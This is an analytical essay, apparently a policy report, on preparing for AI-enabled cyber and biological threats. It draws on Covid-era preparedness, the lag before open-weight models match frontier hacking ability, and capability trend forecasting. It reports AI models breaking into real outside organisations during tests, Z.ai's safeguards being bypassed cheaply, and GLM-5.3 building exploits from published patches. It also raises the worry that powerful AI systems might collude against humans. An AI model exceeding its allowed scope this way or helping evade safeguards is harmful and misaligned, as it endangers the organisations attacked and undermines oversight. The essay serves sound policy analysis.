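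A stockpile is ready immediately, but only for the dangers its buyers had in mind. Drugs chosen for influenza may do nothing against a coronavirus. Masks are useful against more diseases, but hospitals also have to check that they fit staff. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that when Covid arrived, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 Cygnus recommendations, including one on fit-testing protective equipment. Hallett left a full assessment of Britain's stockpiles to a later report, so her findings on preparedness show more about the value of testing than about the value of stockpiles.

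Standing capacity, such as a laboratory network or a vaccine factory with trained staff, can adapt to a disease nobody predicted, but it costs more to maintain and can decay. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had contracts to keep vaccine capacity in reserve, but contamination at its plant prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as planned. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan would therefore encourage owners to make other vaccines in reserved factories during normal years, which brings in some income and reveals faults before an emergency.

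Quick decisions depend partly on leaders, but governments can also prepare to make them. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, could sign contracts only for as much money as it already held, and donations took months to arrive. By then, rich countries were first in line. One study estimates that more than 60% of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries occurred because they signed contracts later. Sharma and colleagues recommend arranging emergency finance beforehand, with clear conditions for releasing it.

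They also want governments to act on suggestive evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. Hallett warns that false alarms do harm and that people stop listening after too many of them. The two positions conflict less if the first steps are easy to reverse. In February 2020, the British government could have started paying private laboratories to expand testing, then cancelled the contracts if the outbreak had faded. This would have cost a tiny fraction of what a lockdown did.

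## Do disasters lead to lasting preparation?

In March 2022, two years into the Covid-19 pandemic, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion to prepare for future biological threats. Congress never approved the money. Governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends, a pattern public health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to tight budgets, weak incentives to pay for global public goods, the difficulty of preparing for something hypothetical, and a tendency to underestimate pandemics. They think Covid made matters worse, because many people who used to be indifferent to public health measures now resist them.

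The cycle matters for AI because many people who worry about AI expect governments to act after a warning shot. Covid killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it should have been an unusually persuasive warning about pandemics.

### What happened to the money?

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the sums that governments announced with what followed. It concludes that the new programmes were severely underfunded, neglected or forgotten. Official documents support some of this, but they show that the post understates both what the European Union promised and what it delivered.

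The post describes the American request correctly. According to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022), the request included $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments and protective equipment, and $28 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The aim was to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and enough doses for the whole country within 130 days. Congress would have committed the money for five years in advance instead of deciding on it every year. This might have protected the funding from later neglect, but it also made the whole plan depend on passing one law.

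By the post's count, only about $770 million followed, less than 1% of the request. The country spent more than that on preparedness, because the request came on top of the regular biodefence budget, according to a report by the White House budget office (OMB, 2023).

The EU did create a new body in 2021, the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA). The post puts its promised budget at €4.5 billion for 2022 to 2027, but *European Health Emergency preparedness and Response Authority (HERA)*, a launch statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave €6 billion. The statement also gave a total of almost €30 billion that included other EU programmes for strengthening health systems. Euronews' *European Commission launches new department for preparing and responding to health emergencies* (2021) reported the €30 billion as HERA's own starting budget, so some readers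 may have expected five times what the EU had promised.

The EU then cut its main health programme, which pays for much of HERA's work, by €1 billion from 2025 onwards, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission earmarks €571.3 million for 2025 EU4Health programme* (2025). The cut was part of a budget revision that paid for urgent support to Ukraine, among other things. The European Commission now lists an indicative HERA budget of €5 billion for the whole period.

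The European Commission's *HERA work plan for 2025* (2025) breaks down the budget for each year, in millions of euros:

| Year | Buying and stockpiling medical supplies | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 666 | 617 | 1,283 |
| 2023 | 658 | 610 | 1,268 |
| 2024 | 10 | 721 | 731 |
| 2025 (provisional) | No amount given | 581 | 581 |

The four years total about €3.86 billion. The post's total is €3.28 billion because it omits €223 million of research money in 2025 and contains an addition error.

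HERA's annual budget fell by more than half, and nearly all of the fall was in medical supplies, after the EU's civil protection programme stopped contributing. The budget for everything else, mostly research and manufacturing capacity, was only 6% lower in 2025 than in 2022. The smaller budget isn't necessarily neglect, because a stockpile costs most while a government is building it, but drugs and masks expire and need replacing. If HERA's budget stays at the 2025 level for two more years, its total will be almost exactly the revised €5 billion, which is €1 billion less than originally promised. The total could be lower, because the EU planned to make the largest share of its cuts in 2027.

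Even the reduced budget is large by past standards. The EU set aside only €5.4 million for health crisis preparedness from 2014 to 2020, according to the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations*. HERA's budget for 2025 alone is more than 100 times that, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. HERA has reserved factory capacity for 325 million vaccine doses a year, and in 2022 it bought supplies and donated them to European countries with mpox outbreaks. Nobody knows how well it would handle another pandemic, because the Commission has never activated HERA's crisis mode. The EU produced its first plan for health crises only in November 2025, and the first exercise is due in 2026, according to EPR's *Prevention, Preparedness and Response of Health Crises*.

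The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for pandemics. According to the post, the fund received $3.1 billion, slightly more than the $3 billion that governments and other donors had pledged, but it still needed another $1 billion. The pledges were also modest, since the White House alone had asked Congress for $4.5 billion to start such a fund.

In May 2025, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. It is legally binding, but the WHO has no direct power to enforce it and the United States is not taking part. Members also postponed agreeing on the rules for sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, add that the agreement's guidance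 on fair access to vaccines and lasting funding is missing or non-binding.

The United States has cut existing work too. In August 2025, its health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, even though mRNA had produced some of the most successful Covid vaccines. Meanwhile, the European Commission promised nearly €74 million over two years to CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases (Agence Europe, *European Commission allocates nearly €74 million over two years*, May 2026). The €6 billion in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €6b global health plan to fight future epidemics, misinformation* refers to health investments that the Commission had already mobilised.

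The LessWrong post's figures for the damage done by Covid also need some correction. It gives at least 6 million deaths and more than 25 million excess deaths, while Chatham House gives more than 7 million official deaths and between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths. The post originally put the economic loss at $82 trillion, but changed this to between $17 trillion and $35 trillion after a reader pointed out that the first figure was the worst of four scenarios drawn up in May 2020. It also lists £460 million for pandemic prevention in Britain, but gives no earlier promise to compare it with.

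### Should people stop hoping for a warning shot?

The post argues that people should put less hope in governments reacting sensibly to an AI warning shot, unless it is more drastic than Covid or easier to act on. Pandemics should be an easy case for learning from warnings, because natural outbreaks happen from time to time and most are mild. With AI, there might be only one warning.

Several readers thought the evidence was weaker than the title suggested. One reviewed the three main programmes and found that the Pandemic Fund had met its pledges, HERA had received about three-quarters of its money with two years to go, and the American programme had never existed because Congress didn't pass it. On this view, governments may never have committed to prepare, rather than making a commitment and then forgetting it.

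That difference affects how to use an AI disaster to win support for preparation. If governments abandon their commitments, it helps to commit the money in advance, for example with a ten-year fund. If they never commit, supporters need to pass a law while people are still paying attention. The Biden administration made its request two years after the pandemic began, which may have been too late.

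Another reader objected that funding isn't the same as learning. A country could remove legal barriers to faster vaccine trials at little cost, or spend billions on programmes that achieve nothing. Some learning has taken place. The post accepts that scientists know more about manufacturing mRNA vaccines, and several governments have held inquiries into their own response. But people have drawn conflicting lessons. One reader thought governments had overreacted and harmed children and young adults who were at little risk from the virus. Voters who agree may oppose a strong response next time, even if their government has prepared it well.

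A third reader suggested a way to work out how much the United States should spend. The post values the health that Americans lost in the pandemic at about $5 trillion. If there is a 1% chance each year of something comparable, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. The reader thought that spending up to $10 billion a year might be reasonable, which would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by a fifth. The Biden request averaged $17.6 billion a year, so it would have had to reduce the loss by about 35% to pay for itself, or 25% if the loss also includes the $2 trillion of output that the post says the country lost in 2020. Congress may therefore have turned down a good investment, but nobody had shown that these programmes would reduce the loss that much. Another reader suspected that governments had rushed such plans in order to be seen doing something.

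The post is right that we should be less hopeful that disasters lead to lasting preparation, but HERA is a reason to keep some hope. Covid led the EU to spend far more on preparedness than before, and most of the increase outside stockpiling remained four years later.

### Covid and gradual AI progress

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made a related comparison in 2020, while the pandemic was spreading. Many people expected AI to be safer if it advanced gradually, because institutions would have time to learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree that the danger was real. By one definition, progress is gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

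Krakovna argued that most institutions had wasted their opportunities to prepare for Covid. Governments had seen SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. She thought people might similarly dismiss each advance in AI as not real AI until it was too late. She wasn't sure that gradual AI progress would be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improved.

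Other researchers questioned the comparison. One pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act on Covid, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be quick enough for AI if they had several years. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2020, because if Chinese firms match Mythos as quickly as Health-ISAC expected, a hospital may not have time to replace its equipment, even if the government takes only two months to decide to pay for it.

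The same researcher thought Covid had created unfamiliar problems. A country short of masks would normally import them from a place without an outbreak, but in 2020 the outbreak was everywhere. The researcher expected AI to be different, because the underlying causes of bad behaviour should appear in weaker systems first, where developers could study them early. Others replied that many of the Covid failures were familiar and simple. Regulators held up testing, and governments delayed lockdowns when simple arithmetic showed they needed to act. The researcher conceded that this weakened the argument.

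Developers can also decide not to release a dangerous AI system, a choice nobody has with a new virus. This helps if the danger is an AI system that acts against people on its own, provided that every developer able to build one is careful. It does little to stop criminals from using an open-weight model that is already public.

One critic thought the pandemic was more like a sudden jump in AI than gradual progress, because the virus seemed to come from nowhere, whereas people would see AI gradually improving in their everyday work. Krakovna responded by treating the pandemic as two separate tests of institutions. Their response after January 2020 shows how they handle a danger that grows over months, while their lack of readiness before then shows what they do with years of warning.

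She later noticed that governments generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than they had against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least on threats like those they have already faced. Governments might learn from a series of small AI incidents in the same way. But practice doesn't always help. Britain was slow to lock down against the Alpha variant even after it had seen the harm delay could do.

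### When does a crisis change policy?

Chatham House looked at three past crises to see why some lead to lasting reform. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, so governments had a shared interest in acting. Central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and powers to intervene, and they understood how the trouble was spreading. The resulting reforms included the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. One of the new rules automatically imposes extra supervision and higher capital requirements on any bank that scores above a set threshold for its importance to the financial system, so it keeps working after the public has lost interest. However, poorer countries had little say in the reforms, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

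The WannaCry worm led to a smaller change. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The National Cyber Security Centre was new but had the technical credibility to coordinate the British response, and the government later centralised how it handles cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. The British reform was also limited, because WannaCry exploited a known flaw, and organising emergency teams better doesn't replace hospitals' old computers.

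Covid did far more damage than WannaCry, but Chatham House finds that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international system for dealing with similar threats. Governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the WHO could not make countries cooperate.

It also helps to have a proposal ready. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a phase-down of a family of refrigerant gases to the treaty on the ozone layer. A full American-led draft existed years before other countries were willing to agree, so negotiations could move relatively quickly once they were.

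Chatham House drew its conditions from the same three crises it uses to illustrate them, so those crises can't also test them. Nuclear accidents provide a partial check, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed when each of the best-known ones happened. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation and led to no treaty. After Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe in 1986, and its source was unmistakable, countries agreed on two binding conventions within about five months. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. So having an institution in place isn't enough to produce a binding agreement, and governments seem more likely to accept one when an accident elsewhere has harmed their own people.

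Chatham House warns that crises have often led to new governance, but that the results have not been reliably good.

### What followed the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers broke into the computer systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Several responses had followed by early December:

- In September, six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. The US government also announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.
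- In October, Britain announced its £415 million for AI security, and the US national cyber director launched the hospital pilot in South Carolina.
- In November, California sued OpenAI over one of the break-ins, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A group of nonprofits separately sued several companies to block further development of the most advanced models.

None of these is a new law requiring developers to test their models more safely. It is also hard to tell how much the break-ins influenced them. The British package and the hospital pilot may have been more a response to Mythos, which had alarmed people in cybersecurity since April. The nonprofits' case relies partly on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

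The incidents met some of Chatham House's conditions. Developers acknowledged that their own models had broken in, which avoided the kind of long argument about the source that followed Covid. Britain already had an AI Security Institute that it could give more money. The heads of three leading developers had published proposals, although any American law would have to settle their disagreement about the government's role. But unlike WannaCry, the break-ins didn't disrupt hospitals, and no international body had authority over the companies. On the evidence so far, WannaCry is the closest of the three cases to these incidents, because most of the response has taken place within individual countries.

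The lawsuits may have effects long after the public has stopped paying attention. If a court decides that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, other developers will have a better idea of what the law requires. But a ruling could take years, and the parties could settle first.

Budgets are easier to track. HERA's budget stayed above €1.2 billion for two years and fell sharply in the third. If the British package follows the same path, it will appear well funded in 2027 and 2028, and any neglect will begin to show in 2029.

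## How long do defenders have after a dangerous capability first appears?

In 2026, open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of earlier frontier models after roughly four to seven months. A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its computers can't finish in that time, even if it starts on the day the frontier model appears. Some attackers won't have to wait that long, because they can steal a frontier model or build one. Others will need more than a capable model to do serious harm.

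### Should governments deny access or only delay it?

Toner wrote her 2025 essay on adaptation buffers as a reply to people who want to stop dangerous models from spreading at all. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for this approach. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, developers would guard the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and technical safeguards would make the models less likely to help with attacks.

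Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new disease, that somebody will probably try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she disagrees that the only answer is to keep such models from most people indefinitely.

Toner objects that any fixed level of ability costs less over time. Export controls can limit how many organisations build computing clusters with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't prevent someone from putting eight chips in a basement, where a dangerous ability will eventually be able to run. Toner imagines what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling. Inspectors would at first have watched a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land,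 because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that adaptation fails when defences take longer to build than models take to spread. A new vaccine factory takes years to build, so a lag of a few months would leave the world almost as exposed as no lag. If chip tracking delayed the spread of a dangerous model by several years, it could be worth some intrusion even though it wouldn't work for ever.

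Toner supports a temporary delay, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the delay ends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would keep restricting access, while Toner would rely on the defences people had built in the meantime.

She limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from an AI system acting on its own, because societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves.

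### The British measurement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each one, AISI looked for closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) that had done about as well on the same tests. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's release.

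The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight suited an expert with more than ten years of it. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

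The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released. So the headline lag of 4 to 7 months applies to the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on this attack.

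AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, which suggests that the lag has since shortened. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

These tests are easier than attacking a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Two models that perform equally well in these tests might perform very differently against a bank. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

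We also can't apply the figure of 4 to 7 months to biology, because AISI tested only hacking. Open-weight models might take more or less time than that to match the frontier at helping someone make a pathogen, and their users would still need a laboratory.

Cost was only a minor obstacle. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

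### Why Epoch AI's figure is slightly different

In October 2026, Barry gave the research group Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had run its own tests on every model, whereas Epoch combines results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, many of them published by other organisations, into a single index. This lets Epoch compare models that have no tests in common, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores are based on only a few results.

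By then Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April).

The two organisations also measure the lag differently. AISI stops counting when the open-weight model is released. Epoch counted up to its comparison in mid-October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 for download at the end of August. By AISI's method, Epoch's scores give a lag of about four to six months, so they aren't evidence that the gap widened after July. AISI's method is more useful to a defender who wants to know how soon a new ability will spread.

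A model can catch up in general ability but still lag in hacking. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index of general ability. But when the US standards agency NIST tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 known software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason. Developers can cheaply improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, but Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a model trained on the answers that remain would lack that skill.

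That obstacle did not hold every developer back for long. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks directly, in controlled environments.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. Selected defenders could use it through Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits.

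*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security) in under three weeks.

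Glasswing's results are due partly to the model and partly to a surge in spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of free software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Counts of flaws also don't measure how many organisations have installed the repairs.

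Other developers soon began to catch up. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten AISI test runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing's partners used succeeded in six of ten runs and was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on servers it controlled, so it could still watch for misuse.

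On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Selected security partners tested the model during those weeks, and then anyone could download it. Defenders therefore had a little under five months between the Mythos announcement and the public release. AISI's lag implied a match for Mythos between August and November, and Health-ISAC had projected one between October and the following April.

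Whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up depends on the test. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's tests, as reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), and the third comes from Epoch.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |
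| Epoch's hacking index | 160 | 165 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. On Epoch's index, the gap is as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Z.ai had added safeguards, including training the model to reject malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai defended releasing the model by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. That is a fair criticism of Glasswing, which left most defenders out.

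The adaptation buffer also depends on how early people see a capability coming, and the jump in April greatly reduced that warning. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it could have been anywhere from three to 13. A planner who trusted the trend would have expected a similar model in November 2026 and an open-weight match between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 arrived six to nine months before that. The jump therefore took away at least as much of this planner's preparation time as the lag before an open-weight match provided.

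Closed models have since improved. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. If the lag holds, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

### Was the alarm justified?

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't allow. Epoch concluded in June that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that it was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Epoch still concluded that the danger wasn't just hype, because defenders would have to repair flaws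 much faster if everyone had such a model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, made the strongest criticism of the alarm. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he pointed out that people had raised similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He also thought few attackers could afford to run such a large model. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day.

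That protection turned out to be weak. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. That is a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess, and at one byte per parameter, the model fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Lambert had warned readers not to rely on his estimate, and said that open models might stay close to the frontier in narrow areas such as code.

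A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of harm. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up.

A run of critical flaws then appeared in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Some people called it Black October. Lambert revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a change that would be expensive and hard work. He said technology companies were having to work much harder, but he had not seen public infrastructure fail.

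Black October is weak evidence about open-weight models in particular. It consisted largely of people disclosing flaws, and security researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The quiet month before Black October is also weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

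A bigger problem with Lambert's comparison is that defenders had already spent almost five months repairing software with help from Mythos Preview and other frontier models when GLM-5.3 came out. They would not have had that head start if Mythos had leaked in April. We would expect a quiet September both if Glasswing had worked and if the danger had been small from the beginning.

### Why the lag can mislead

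The lag gives no protection against states that can steal or build a frontier model. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to another Epoch AI comparison. An intelligence agency working with a national AI company might use the company's best model before the public can.

A model can also become more dangerous after its release, because programmers can write better software around it that gives it tools, breaks an attack into steps and checks the results. In June, AISLE claimed that its software of this kind was already outperforming Mythos in several tests (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). AISLE sells security products, so the claim needs independent testing.

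Further training can do even more. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from additional training. GLM-5.2 had scored zero at taking control of open-source programs. Anyone with enough skill, computing power and training tasks could in principle have made the same improvement from June onwards. Toner had worried about such sudden gains in models already in circulation.

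Many attackers also don't need the most capable models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single hard task holds most criminals back. They would gain more from a private assistant that is good enough at many ordinary tasks and that no company can monitor or switch off. On this view, when open models match Mythos matters less than when they become useful to criminal gangs, which may already have happened.

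Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a repair before users receive the update. Attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, which saves them part of the search. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published code for repairs to the Firefox browser. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

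The team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing before it could attack Firefox that cheaply, and about as much on Google's Chrome without success. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

The true lag could be longer than the published figures, because developers can train for well-known public tests, which makes their models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for hacking, a lag of 4 to 7 months would be about 8 to 14 months. The extra time would help a software company a great deal, but the hospital that needs 18 months would still not have enough.

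### Does early release build defences or use up the time for them?

If the buffer is short, people could keep dangerous models private for longer. They could also let weaker models circulate early, so that society learns to cope before stronger ones arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed both possibilities in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). They disagree mainly about how suddenly the danger will come.

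Narayanan compares early exposure to building an immune system. If weak models spread, defenders meet small versions of each problem and can strengthen their defences as the models improve. If restrictions keep every dangerous model private and then fail, defenders will face a very strong model without having practised on weaker ones.

Cotra replies that this makes two assumptions. The first is that defence wins in the end if people build it up step by step. She doubts this partly because defenders would rely on AI systems to stop other AI systems, and very powerful ones might cooperate against humans. The second is that if defence is going to lose, there will be a clear warning first. Narayanan accepts that he is assuming both. He thinks that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured enough.

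He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that the balance shifts towards attackers as models improve. To look for it, he would revive something like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a US military research contest that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended software within seconds. AISI's simulated networks can't show such a shift, because nobody defends them.

Cotra then asks Narayanan to imagine a trial showing that AI can talk secondary-school students through making smallpox. He would mainly tighten checks on the materials and on the people who order them. He could accept some kind of pause in AI development, but only if open models were far enough behind that a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Cotra worries that they might not be, and that people might then wish they had restricted open models two years earlier. She is torn, because open models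 also let outsiders study AI's abilities without needing a company's permission.

Narayanan sees some value in being able to restrict them, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies doing it in advance. Nobody had shown that a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of materials or practical skill, stopped attackers. He also thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took away freedoms to prevent speculative harms.

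The events of 2026 fit Narayanan's account best for large software companies, which have engineers who can learn from each new model. According to Lambert in October, the disruption had been confined to organisations that run large digital products. But a model that roughly matched Mythos Preview arrived only about two months after GLM-5.2, which couldn't take control of open-source programs in Anthropic's test. An organisation that needs a year to change anything could not have learned much from the weaker model in that time.

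Early exposure is also a much worse way to learn in biology, because a small outbreak can grow into a pandemic, whereas a company can recover from a small cyberattack and repair the flaw. Narayanan himself thought the world was "in a terrible position" on pandemics even without AI, and that governments should spend heavily on them.

Giving defenders early access to a model could provide some of the practice without also giving the model to attackers. Glasswing's partners had almost five months of early access, and Z.ai's had two weeks. Neither would have helped a hospital much if its scanner couldn't be patched, because the hospital would have had to replace the scanner.

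## Can capability trends date the next disruptive advance?

A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its computers can't wait for a dangerous model to appear, because open-weight models have recently caught up within four to seven months. It has to start earlier, so it needs an estimate of when the frontier will reach the dangerous level. The usual way to make one is to extend a trend:

1. Choose a measure of what AI models can do.
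2. Fit a trend to past scores.
3. Name the level at which the harm becomes feasible.
4. Solve for the date when the trend reaches that level.

If the measure doubles at regular intervals, the last step is

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target value to the current value. Going from 10 to 80 takes three doublings, so a measure that doubles every four months would get there in a year.

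### From 27 hours to a working month

Forecasters most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The latest figures come from the nonprofit METR, whose *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

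Suppose some harm becomes feasible when models can do a working month of skilled work, or 167 hours. That is 6.2 times the current level, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about 9.5 months, in early September 2027. But METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would take about 18 months, until June 2028.

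| Threshold | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |

If a working month were the right threshold for an attack on the hospital, whether new computers arrived in time would depend on the doubling time. If the hospital ordered them in November 2026, they would all be in place in May 2028. An open-weight model could carry out the attack between January and April 2028 on the faster trend, while on the slower trend the hospital would be ready several months early.

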